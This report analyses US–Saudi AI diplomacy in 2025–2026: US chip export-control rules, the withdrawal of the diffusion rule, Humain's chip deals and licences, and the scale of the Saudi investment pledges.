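# US–Saudi AI diplomacy, 2025–2026: the Riyadh visit, the chip deals and the Strategic AI Partnership

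## Chip export controls and Saudi AI plans before the Riyadh visit

In May 2025 President Donald Trump visited Riyadh, announced a Saudi pledge to invest $600 billion in the United States, and opened the way for sales of advanced American AI chips to the kingdom. Saudi Crown Prince and Prime Minister Mohammed bin Salman came to Washington in November. The two governments then signed the Strategic AI Partnership, and the United States approved a first large chip export to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Companies use AI chips (GPUs) in large numbers to train and run AI models, so a country's supply of chips limits what AI it can build or host.

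The main designers of these chips, Nvidia and AMD, are American. In *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US research institute, describes chip design as the only ingredient of advanced AI in which the United States has a monopoly. The others it lists are data, algorithms and power-hungry data centres. "Monopoly" is a little strong, since the Chinese company Huawei also designs AI chips, but the American lead is large enough that Washington can decide, for most of the world, who gets the best chips and how many.

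### How a chip export licence works

An export licence is US government permission to ship a controlled product to a named buyer abroad, often with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules, grants or refuses licences and monitors compliance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, notes in decision *B-337935* that Commerce is also solely responsible for investigating violations and enforcing the rules. Howard Lutnick oversaw BIS as Commerce Secretary when the Saudi deals came up for approval.

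Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the product and its destination. BIS gives each controlled product a classification number (the most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090) and sorts countries into lettered groups. The groups that matter here are D:1, for countries that raise national security concerns; D:4, for those that raise concerns about the spread of missile technology; and D:5, for those under a US arms embargo, including China. A country in a D group can still avoid the chip controls if BIS also lists it, as it does Cyprus, in A:5 or A:6, which receive more favourable treatment.

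BIS first required licences for these chips in October 2022, but only for China and Macau. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, extended the requirement to every country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. That provision does not name Saudi Arabia, but *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists it among the countries covered, along with the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman, Egypt and Vietnam. BIS also widened its foreign direct product rule, which brings certain chips made in foreign factories under US control when the factories rely on American technology. Without that, the controls would have had a large gap, because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

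From late 2023, Saudi buyers could not lawfully import top-end AI chips without BIS's consent. BIS adopted a presumption of approval for countries outside D:5, and a presumption of denial where the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. A Saudi company building a data centre in Riyadh could therefore expect approval, while a Chinese company building one there could expect a refusal. The presumptions did not determine how long BIS would take, how many chips it would allow at once, or what conditions it would write into the licence.

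### How China might use chips in the Gulf

BIS said it widened the requirement because chips sold to a country on the list might be diverted to China or Macau. The simplest way is resale or smuggling, which could happen without the Saudi government's involvement. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University argues in *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* that advanced hardware in a Gulf data centre becomes a target for Chinese and Russian acquisition whatever the host intends, and that nobody can easily guarantee that technology licensed for Riyadh will stay there.

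A Chinese company can also use the chips without importing them, by renting them from a cloud provider in a third country and training its model there remotely. CFR reports ample evidence of Chinese firms doing this through shell companies, though the cases are from Southeast Asia. For the Gulf, the evidence is of commercial ties. Huawei was an important supplier to G42, the leading AI company of the UAE, until the US government made G42 give up its Chinese hardware as a condition of an investment from Microsoft in 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points to Chinese inroads in the region and cites Huawei's cloud service in Saudi Arabia. These ties make the worry about Chinese access to the chips reasonable, but CFR reports no case of American chips leaking from the kingdom.

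The 2023 controls dealt with the rental of chips much less directly than with their shipment. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance warning of the possible consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models, but a rule specifically on remote access came only in November 2026. BIS (2026) announced the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence, wherever the chips are going, if it knows that they will serve a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days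 to obtain a licence. The rule also contains assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster calls contestable, so the law as it stood in 2025 remains in dispute. When the US and Saudi governments were negotiating, the clearest way in practice to bar Chinese tenants from a Saudi data centre was through the conditions of the individual licence.

### The AI diffusion rule

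In its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace this case-by-case system with a worldwide one. The AI diffusion rule required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere and set out who could receive them and in what quantities. BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. It set no limit on sales to tier 1, which was the United States and 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargo group, which stayed under the strictest controls. All other countries fell into tier 2, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Tier 2 had some 150 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE but also Israel, India and Switzerland.

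The rule set quotas for tier 2 countries, with several ways around them. BIS measured the quotas in units of computing power, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the equivalents in chips of the time.

| Route into Saudi Arabia under the rule | Limit, in advanced GPUs |
|---|---|
| Small orders | Up to about 1,700, with no licence and outside the country cap |
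| Sales to buyers without trusted status | 50,000 for the whole country |
| The same sales, if the kingdom signed a technology-security agreement with Washington | 100,000 for the whole country |
| A Saudi company with trusted status ("National Verified End User") | 320,000 over two years |
| An American or other tier 1 company with trusted status ("Universal Verified End User") | Up to 7% of the company's worldwide AI computing capacity |

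Chips that went to a company with trusted status did not count against the country's cap, as BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A Saudi state company could have bought hundreds of thousands of chips under the Biden rule if it had earned that status. The status came with requirements on ownership, staff, supply chain and cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, a demanding US government security standard for cloud services. The rule would also have let Washington monitor how data centres abroad used the chips.

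The Gulf states were furious at their placement, according to CFR. American AI developers and cloud companies also objected, arguing that the caps would hold back their own growth and push tier 2 countries towards Chinese equipment. Defenders of the rule replied that, without limits, Chinese and Russian organisations would buy computing time from cloud companies in these countries. The Center on Global Energy Policy was unsure which side had the better case. It said that controls work better against countries far behind in technology than against a near-equal like China, which had produced Huawei's newer chips and the AI company DeepSeek despite the controls.

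CFR estimated that the May 2025 deals might allow Saudi Arabia and the UAE together to import more than one million chips. At the doubled cap, the two countries could have imported 200,000 between them, and any more would have had to go through the small-order exemption or companies with trusted status.

### What the withdrawal of May 2025 changed

On 13 May 2025, while Trump was in Riyadh and two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department dropped the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded "to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, who headed BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it. A formal repeal and a replacement rule would follow later. David Sacks, the White House adviser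 on AI and cryptocurrency, was in Riyadh during the visit.

Saudi companies still could not buy chips freely, because BIS went on enforcing the 2023 licence requirement, which predated the diffusion rule. But BIS had folded that requirement into the diffusion rule's worldwide one, so when it stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether any of the older requirement remained, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance on buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Greenberg Traurig concluded in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* that the 2023 requirement had stayed fully in force for these buyers, wherever they were located.

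*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule published in the Federal Register in July 2026, explains how the controls applied to destinations such as Saudi Arabia. The regulations still required a licence worldwide, but in keeping with its May 2025 guidance, BIS was enforcing that requirement only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau. For eighteen months, the control on chips for Saudi Arabia therefore depended on which part of the abandoned diffusion rule BIS chose to enforce. On 19 November 2026, BIS formally repealed most of that rule and restored the older requirement, Morrison Foerster reports.

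The withdrawal removed the cap on chip sales but left the licensing requirement in place. Under the diffusion rule, a Saudi buyer would have known its quota and the security standards it had to meet to raise it. After May 2025 there was no quota, and the announcement set no new criteria for approving buyers. Officials had to approve each large sale separately, with wide discretion over quantities, timing and conditions. This is why a deal that two companies announced in Riyadh in May could still be waiting for chips months later, and why the licence of November 2025 mattered.

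In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5 and gave UAE government agencies and a list of approved companies access to advanced chips without a licence. The rule applied only to the UAE, so Saudi buyers still needed a licence.

### The Saudi side: PIF and Humain

The crown prince launched Humain, the main buyer on the Saudi side, on 12 May 2025, the day before Trump arrived. Humain is a company of the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia Launches New AI Firm Ahead of Trump’s Visit* (2025) valued at $925 billion. The timing may have been deliberate, and PIF's representatives made use of it. FTI Consulting, which distributes material for the fund in the United States, emailed the press release to a contact that same morning with a note that mentioned preparations for the president's visit.

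According to PIF's release, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), Humain was to run data centres and cloud services, develop AI models (including a large language model for Arabic), buy hardware, and combine the kingdom's various data-centre projects in one company. The release gives no budget, number of chips or data-centre capacity. It does show that Mohammed bin Salman chairs both PIF and Humain. An American licence for Humain is therefore in effect a licence for the Saudi state, and Trump's counterpart in the talks also chaired the company that wanted the chips.

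PIF owned Humain at its launch. In November 2026 the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51% (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). Aramco is to contribute the $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets. Humain aims to have 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. It has also been preparing for a possible share listing, although *From launch to IPO* (Arab News, 2026) found no firm date or size for one.

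Saudi Arabia wants AI to help make its economy less dependent on oil. PIF presents AI as part of Vision 2030, the national diversification plan, and hopes to attract foreign talent, create intellectual property at home and make the kingdom a hub that serves other countries. It cites the kingdom's location where three continents meet, its young population and its first place for government AI strategy in the 2024 Global AI Index, a category that ranks plans rather than computing capacity. For American AI companies, the more practical attractions are land, energy and money. CFR notes that slow permits and a crowded electricity grid hold up new data centres in the United States, while the Gulf states have abundant capital and power and accommodating regulators. The Gulf states lack chips and experienced AI engineers.

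CSET describes the American aims as getting the Gulf to build on US rather than Chinese technology, opening new markets for chips and cloud services, and drawing Gulf capital into AI development led by American companies. CSET also saw a chance to build security and oversight into the new data centres from the start, but warned that without effective oversight and lasting US leverage, the result could be American in little more than its equipment.

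## What the governments signed, and what the investment figures show

On 13 May 2025 in Riyadh, Trump and the crown prince signed the Strategic Economic Partnership. Emirates 24/7, relaying the Saudi Press Agency, lists it separately from the memoranda that officials then exchanged in front of the two leaders, so it was probably a general framework with more specific documents under it. Fox Business, in *Trump signs 'strategic economic partnership' with Saudi Arabia* (2025), counted roughly a dozen of those documents, all memoranda of understanding or letters of intent. Neither government appears to have published the text of the partnership. The main public source for the $600 billion figure is a fact sheet that the White House issued during the visit.

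### What makes up the $600 billion

The White House's *Fact Sheet* of May 2025 announces a Saudi commitment "to invest in the United States". It gives dollar values for ten items, which add up to $282.8 billion, or 47% of the pledge. The White House described them as the first deals and "just a few of the many", but did not list the rest. The ten items differ considerably in who pays whom.

| Direction of the money | Items | Total |
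|---|---|---|
| Investment in the United States | DataVolt's AI data centres and energy infrastructure ($20 billion); three investment funds for energy, aerospace and defence, and sport ($14 billion); Shamekh IV Solutions, a maker of medical fluids ($5.8 billion) | $39.8 billion |
| Saudi purchases from US firms | Arms (nearly $142 billion); GE Vernova gas turbines and energy equipment ($14.2 billion); Boeing aircraft ($4.8 billion); engineering services for Saudi building projects ($2 billion) | $163 billion |
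| Spending "in both countries" | Google, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD, Uber and DataVolt | $80 billion |

The headline figure of $600 billion is for investment in the United States, but such investment comes to about 7% of that. Even this share is probably too high, because the funds have only "a strong emphasis" on the United States, and Shamekh's $5.8 billion includes a plant in Michigan but may include other things.

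It is less clear where the $80 billion would be spent, because five of the six companies are American and the White House did not say how much each would spend or in which country. Even if all of it went to the United States, the total would be only $120 billion, a fifth of the pledge. DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer, also appears twice, and it is unclear from the fact sheet whether its $20 billion is part of the $80 billion. If it is, the items with stated values add up to less than $283 billion.

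DataVolt's plan is the most important item for AI because it is the only one that would clearly put Saudi money into American AI data centres. The White House says cautiously that the company "is moving forward with plans to invest". The fact sheet gives no sites, power capacity or completion date, and it lists no sales of AI chips to the kingdom. AMD is among the six companies, but the fact sheet does not mention Nvidia or Humain. The companies announced their chip deals separately.

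Arms, at $142 billion, make up half of the priced total. The White House called the package a signed agreement, but in the same passage it referred to "the sales that we intend to complete". Hürriyet Daily News' *US, Saudi Arabia sign strategic economic partnership document*, citing the Saudi channel Al Ekhbariya, describes the paper that the two defence ministries signed as a letter of intent. The $142 billion exceeds the value of all the government-to-government arms sales then active between the two countries ($129 billion) and is almost eleven times the value of American goods exports to Saudi Arabia in 2024 ($13.2 billion). Sales on that scale would take many years even if both governments fully intended to complete them.

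### The rise to almost $1 trillion

Mohammed bin Salman raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion on his visit to Washington in November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* of 18 November says the money will go into American "infrastructure, technology, and industry", but gives no dollar amount for any of the investments. So nobody outside the two governments can tell how much of the extra $400 billion is investment and how much is purchases, as they can for part of the May figure. Neither fact sheet sets a date by which Saudi Arabia must have spent the money, so nobody can show in any given year that it has broken the pledge.

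The same fact sheet covers a defence agreement, a declaration on civil nuclear energy, a framework on critical minerals and an AI memorandum of understanding. According to its only sentence on the AI memorandum's content, the memorandum gives Saudi Arabia access to "world-leading American systems" while protecting US technology from foreign influence.

The next day, the State Department's *Joint Statement* (2025) gave a fuller description of the Strategic AI Partnership, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, had signed. According to the statement, the partnership covers supplying advanced semiconductors, developing AI applications, building AI infrastructure and "national capabilities", and investment between the two countries. It relies on the kingdom's land, energy and location to build clusters of AI facilities to meet "local, regional,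 and global demand".

The White House did not mention semiconductors in its sentence on the memorandum, and the ministers did not mention foreign influence, although they spoke in general terms of economic security. The Saudi communications ministry was the most direct about hardware. It said the aim was to provide advanced GPUs and build data centres across the kingdom, along with joint research and the transfer of knowledge (Gad, 2025, *Saudi Arabia, US forge AI strategic partnership*). Each government seems to have emphasised the part of the agreement that its own public would like best.

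The reference to global demand raises the problem of remote rental again, and the statement does not specify who decides which foreign customers may use Saudi data centres.

### One document or two

The governments probably signed only one AI agreement, although accounts differ on its name and date. Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025) traces the memorandum to the meeting between Trump and the crown prince on Tuesday 18 November and says that the announcement came late that day. Zawya puts the signing by Rubio and Prince Faisal on the sidelines of that meeting, also on Tuesday. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) puts it on Wednesday, but that is also the date of the joint statement, which could explain the discrepancy. None of these accounts describes two AI signings, and the memorandum and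 the partnership cover overlapping subjects. The simplest explanation is that the White House used the generic name for the document and the State Department used its title.

Neither government appears to have published the text of the memorandum, which would show exactly what they signed. *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), from MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reproduces the State Department's statement but not the memorandum. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the memorandum refers readers to the White House fact sheet.

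The most reasonable assumption is that the agreement is not legally binding, though nobody can be certain without the text. Governments usually choose a memorandum of understanding when they want a political commitment rather than a legal one, and the public descriptions contain nothing that reads like an obligation. A document called a memorandum can still contain binding terms, however. The agreement's legal status matters less in practice than one might expect, because chips for Saudi Arabia need an export licence either way. BIS may learn from a memorandum what the president wants, but the memorandum does not replace the licence.

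### What the public AI texts leave out

The White House and the State Department did not say how many chips Saudi Arabia could buy after November 2025, what type, when they would be delivered or who the buyer would be. The numbers are in the Commerce Department's approval of chips for Humain, which came in the same week.

The security terms are not public either. The White House listed protection from foreign influence as an aim, but the public does not know whether American officials may inspect the data centres, whether Chinese companies may rent capacity in them, what Huawei equipment the kingdom must give up, or what Washington may do if chips disappear. The unpublished text may cover some of these points, but outsiders cannot check it the way they could check the AI diffusion rule.

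AI safety does not come up. The two ministers spoke of productivity, growth and the use of AI in health, education, energy, mining and transport. They announced no commitment to test powerful models before release, to keep them from helping with cyberattacks or weapons, or to tell each other about serious incidents. That may be reasonable in an agreement about hardware and investment, but the kingdom also plans to develop its own models, and the supply of chips gives the United States its strongest leverage when asking a partner for such commitments.

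### The pledge against the statistics

The White House's May fact sheet put Saudi direct investment in the United States at $9.5 billion "in 2023". This is the stock of investment, the total Saudi investors had built up by the end of that year, not the amount they invested during it. Direct investment means owning at least 10% of a business, so the figure excludes government bonds and smaller shareholdings.

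The number comes from SelectUSA's *Foreign Direct Investment (FDI)* (2024), a profile of the kingdom by the US government's investment-promotion programme. The profile shows the stock of Saudi direct investment in the United States falling every year, from $14.3 billion in 2019 to $9.5 billion in 2023. The official series therefore showed Saudi investors slowly reducing their US investments when Trump announced the $600 billion.

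An updated profile from SelectUSA (2026) put the 2023 figure at $17.8 billion, 86% more than before, and the 2024 figure at $16.3 billion. It also recorded a net withdrawal of $1.2 billion during 2024. These figures may change again, since the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (2026) came with new revisions to the totals for 2022 to 2024. Given the size of the 2023 revision, a difference of a billion dollars or two is too small to support an argument.

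It is small next to $600 billion, which is about 37 times the revised stock for 2024. According to the Bureau, investors from all countries added $266 billion to their direct investment in the United States in 2025, and the largest increase from a single country, Germany, was $49 billion. If Saudi Arabia spread $600 billion evenly over ten years, it would have to add $60 billion a year, more than Germany added in 2025. If its investment reached $1 trillion, it would overtake Japan, the largest foreign investor, whose investors hold $827 billion.

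Direct investment is a narrow test, and a fair one should include the other ways Saudi Arabia puts money into the United States. The biggest is government debt. Saudi Arabia held $134.4 billion in US Treasuries in October 2025, about 6% more than in January (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia’s US Treasury holdings rise to $134.4bn*, 2025).

PIF also owns shares in listed American companies, which it must report every quarter. They were worth $28.99 billion on 30 September 2026, 23.5% less than three months earlier, according to Arab News' *SpaceX makes up 80% of Saudi sovereign wealth fund’s US stock investments* (2026). Ehsan (2026) explains in *Saudi Arabia’s Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio in SpaceX* that SpaceX's share price fell, and that the video-game company Electronic Arts no longer counted as a listed holding because PIF and its partners had bought all of it. PIF sold no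 shares in its four remaining companies and bought no more listed shares.

Direct investment, Treasury bonds and listed shares add up to about $180 billion. The sum is rough because the dates differ, a large stake in a listed company can count twice, and private holdings outside the direct-investment figures are missing. The total is still less than a third of the original pledge, and Saudi Arabia took decades to accumulate it.

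The purchase of Electronic Arts, which neither White House fact sheet mentions, is the best evidence that large sums of Saudi money do go into American businesses. AP's *Video game giant Electronic Arts closes $55 billion go-private sale* (2026) names the buyers as PIF, the investment firm Silver Lake and Affinity Partners, which is run by Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner. The deal used $20 billion of debt, and PIF had partners and already owned part of the company, so its new outlay was well below $55 billion. The cash went to the company's former shareholders and did not build a factory or a data centre. It is still Saudi investment, though, and should appear in the Bureau's 2026 figures, due in July 2027.

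### Whether Saudi Arabia can afford it

PIF is the obvious source of the money, but its accounts suggest it could not come close to paying alone. It managed more than $900 billion at the end of 2025 and made a net profit of $17 billion that year, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* (2026). The larger pledge therefore exceeds PIF's total assets under management.

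Most of those assets are also in Saudi Arabia. *كيف توزعت استثمارات PIF السعودي بنهاية 2025؟* (2026), a breakdown by the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, puts the fund's international portfolio at 663 billion riyals, or about $177 billion. The portfolio grew 12% over the year, or roughly $19 billion across all foreign countries. The share of PIF's money abroad had fallen in each of the previous three years, in line with a strategy of developing the Saudi economy.

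The AI partnership also encourages Saudi money to stay in the kingdom, since its purpose is to build data centres there. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia was already investing $21 billion in data centres, and expected the November agreements to encourage more. Whatever PIF spends on these data centres reduces what it can invest in the United States. PIF can borrow, and other Saudi investors, such as Aramco and private companies, can contribute to the pledge, but they would need to contribute an enormous amount.

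The case against taking the pledge at face value is strong. More than half of the May figure has no public breakdown, and most of the rest is for things Saudi Arabia wants to buy. The total is also out of proportion to what Saudi investors own in the United States and to what PIF could spare.

In its published material, the administration presented the $600 billion as a "total package" and the largest set of commercial agreements on record between the two countries, not only as a sum to be invested. On that reading, orders for turbines and aircraft count toward the total because they bring money to American companies and keep Americans in work. Trump said the package could help create up to 2 million American jobs, Fox Business reported.

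This argument has some merit, since the GE Vernova and Boeing orders alone are worth more than all the goods the United States exported to the kingdom in 2024. But the headline claim was about investment, and a country that buys $142 billion of weapons has not invested $142 billion in the United States. The White House called both "investment". The $600 billion makes most sense as a political target, with no deadline, for all kinds of business between the two countries. As a target it is not absurd, but an American data-centre developer can learn very little from it about how much Saudi money is coming. The figure still mattered in Washington, because Lutnick linked access to chips to investment in the United States.

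### Follow-up and Pax Silica

In their joint statement, the two ministers announced no committee, timetable or progress reports, which makes it hard to measure how far the governments have carried out the AI partnership. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) treats Rubio's tour of the Gulf as proof that Washington now values the region for AI infrastructure as well as for oil, shipping lanes and bases. The tour shows continued diplomatic interest, but it isn't a step in carrying out the partnership.

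A more specific test is whether Saudi Arabia has joined Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven countries that signed its declaration at launch, including the United States, Japan and Israel, and 25 by August 2026. Another 2026 text on access to AI and its development had 35 signatories.

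Qatar and the UAE signed the declaration in the same week of January 2026. The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the initiative, also held a first round of talks in Riyadh that week and said discussions about Saudi membership were in the "early stages". Gulf News' *Major move* adds that he pointed to the substantial AI deal the US and Saudi Arabia already had, and did not say whether Washington would invite the kingdom to join. He may have meant that Saudi Arabia needed the group less.

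Saudi Arabia does not appear to have joined since. The Gulf signatories to the statement from the members' June summit in Washington were Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). In November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration, on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) names Israel, the UAE and Qatar as the Middle Eastern signatories.

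Membership might have helped with the investment pledge. The minister who signed for the UAE told The National that his country would get faster reviews from the committee that screens foreign investments in the United States for security risks. That would be useful to any government hoping to invest $1 trillion there. Membership alone does not seem to bring easier access to chips. Qatar also signed, but the July 2026 licence exemption covered only the UAE.

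## Chip deals: announcements, licences and installed capacity

The governments' public texts don't include chip numbers, but the companies and the Commerce Department have released some. During 2025, Humain announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips and hundreds of megawatts of computing capacity with AMD and Qualcomm chips. Commerce publicly approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 chips. By the end of August 2026, Humain had Nvidia and AMD systems serving customers in the kingdom, but they probably drew a few tens of megawatts at most.

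### What the companies announced

Humain announced most of its supply deals during Trump's visit to Riyadh and the crown prince's visit to Washington. The companies give data centre sizes in megawatts (MW), a unit of electrical power, because power limits how many chips a site can run.

| Partner | Announced in May 2025 | Announced by the end of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 18,000 GB300s to start with; several hundred thousand GPUs and up to 500 MW over five years | Up to 600,000 chips over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States |
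| AMD | Up to $10 billion; 500 MW over five years | Joint venture with Cisco for up to 1,000 MW by 2030, starting with 100 MW |
| Amazon Web Services | More than $5 billion | Up to 150,000 AI chips |
| Qualcomm | A partnership on data centres | 200 MW of its AI200 and AI250 chips, starting in 2026 |
| xAI | None | A 500 MW data centre |

The first Nvidia shipment is the most specific item. NVIDIA (2025) described it as a single supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s, the Blackwell-generation product that Washington later used as the unit for its export approvals. The company gave no price or delivery date and called the larger five-year figure a projection.

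AMD and Humain said they would together invest up to $10 billion in a network of data centres reaching from Saudi Arabia to the United States (AMD, 2025). They did not say how they would split the investment, and the $10 billion is not an order for AMD's chips. AMD listed export licensing among the risks to the plan.

The Decoder points out that Amazon's project with Humain is separate from the $5.3 billion cloud region Amazon had already promised the kingdom. In November, Amazon (2025) said it planned to supply and manage up to 150,000 chips for Humain, including its own Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. Some Saudi coverage counted all 150,000 as Nvidia GPUs.

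The 600,000 figure covers sites in the United States as well as Saudi Arabia, and chips installed in the United States need no export licence. Neither company appears to have published the split between the two countries. Accounts differ on what the companies were counting. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) refers to "GPUs or AI infrastructure technologies", which could include other equipment.

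Elon Musk announced the data centre for xAI, his AI company and the maker of the Grok models, at an investment forum in Washington on 19 November, alongside Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Some of the chips in the deal had already been counted in an earlier one, because xAI was to be Humain's partner in launching the 18,000 GB300s that Humain had announced in May. Adding up the headline numbers therefore counts some chips twice.

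None of these announcements is a published purchase contract with a fixed quantity, price and delivery date. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* calls the xAI deal a framework agreement. Amazon announced "plans", and Nvidia a "strategic partnership". The AMD joint venture looks firmer, since AMD, Cisco and Humain all agreed to invest in it (AMD, 2025), but its capacity was also given as an "up to" figure.

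Nvidia and AMD have delivered some of the chips, so binding orders must exist for at least part of the total. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, also assumes that Nvidia has contracts in the Gulf that it will honour. But the public cannot tell how much of the announced total those contracts cover. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* puts the value of the four companies' May agreements at $23 billion, which indicates the scale of Humain's plans but does not show how much it has ordered.

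### What Washington approved

The Commerce Department approved the sales on 19 November 2025, hours after the forum. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, Humain and the Emirati company G42 could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. The wording leaves some doubt about whether each company could buy 35,000 or the two had to share them. Middle East AI News read it as up to 70,000 in total, which is the more natural reading. If the companies had to share, Humain's part was less than 35,000.

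Commerce approved an "equivalent", so the limit seems to be on computing power, and Humain could presumably buy more chips if they were weaker. Commerce did not publish the conversion rate. It also did not say whether AMD's and Qualcomm's chips count towards the same total or need separate licences.

The approval covers 35,000 chips, about 6% of the 600,000 that Humain had said earlier that day it wanted. Some of the 600,000 were for American sites, so the approval covers a larger share of the chips meant for Saudi Arabia. It is also nearly twice the size of the first Nvidia shipment, which made it large enough for Humain to start building.

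The conditions are vague. Commerce said that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor compliance. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that officials were still settling the details when they announced the approval. The terms on inspections and on who may rent the chips are as unclear as they are in the AI memorandum. Commerce also did not say whether Humain must check who ultimately owns its customers, what it must report and how often, when the approval expires, or what happens if Humain breaks the terms.

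In a January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged Commerce to publish the requirements and set a standard time between approval and delivery. It argued that chips lose much of their value during the wait for approval because a better generation soon follows. The memo supports the exports, so the complaint about secrecy does not come only from opponents.

Commerce does not appear to have announced a larger approval for Humain since. AMD and Humain did not mention a new licence when they announced new capacity in 2026. Commerce may still have granted licences without announcing them, because the US government does not routinely publish individual export licences.

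### What is running

Humain had aimed to open its first data centres with American chips in early 2026. On 29 December 2025, less than six weeks after the approval, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced that the first Nvidia shipment had arrived. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) quotes him as hoping to have everything running "before the start of the new year". He did not give the size of the shipment.

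By late August 2026 Humain was selling computing time on Nvidia's B300 systems, which use the same generation of chip as the GB300 in a different server. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce was among the first customers and used the service for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. According to Middle East AI News, Humain said that customers were using more than 90% of the cluster. Humain did not give the cluster's size, so the percentage does not show how much computing capacity was in use. Neither Humain nor Nvidia appears to have announced that the 18,000-chip supercomputer is complete.

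AMD's systems were running by 31 August. AMD (2026) said they were serving customers in the kingdom and abroad. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, called the site AMD's largest cluster outside the United States for inference (running trained models). Amin said Humain would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs during 2026, according to Middle East AI News. Each of these MI355X chips can draw up to 1.4 kilowatts (kW), so 13,000 of them could draw about 18 MW, excluding cooling and other equipment.

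This capacity is real, but the AMD joint venture had planned to start in 2026 with 100 MW of the newer MI450 chips. AMD now plans up to 250 MW of the MI400 series, which includes the MI450, and the first of these chips are due online in the second half of 2027. The companies say the full 1,000 MW by 2030 "remains on track", although the first large phase is about a year late.

### The plan of October 2026

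On 22 October Humain announced up to 84 MW of further Nvidia capacity, or about 27,000 GPUs. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) noted that 50 MW of it was for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes gives the phases:

| Phase | Capacity | GPUs | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 systems | 14 MW | About 6,000 | From the fourth quarter of 2026 |
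| Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, for the American customer | 50 MW | About 15,000 | June 2027 |
| Vera Rubin for Humain's own cloud | 20 MW | About 6,000 | July or August 2027 |

The two Vera Rubin phases total about 21,000 GPUs, which this report divides between them by assuming the same power per chip. Both phases still depended on final agreements. Humain did not say whether the 84 MW counts towards its earlier targets or adds to them.

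The Nvidia cloud appears to have been small in August. Humain said then that it would grow to roughly 35 MW by mid-2027. The 14 MW and 20 MW phases for Humain's own use total 34 MW, leaving almost nothing for the cluster already running, unless the October plan includes it. If all the AMD chips and B300 systems planned for 2026 arrive on time, Humain might end the year with 30 or 40 MW of American AI hardware.

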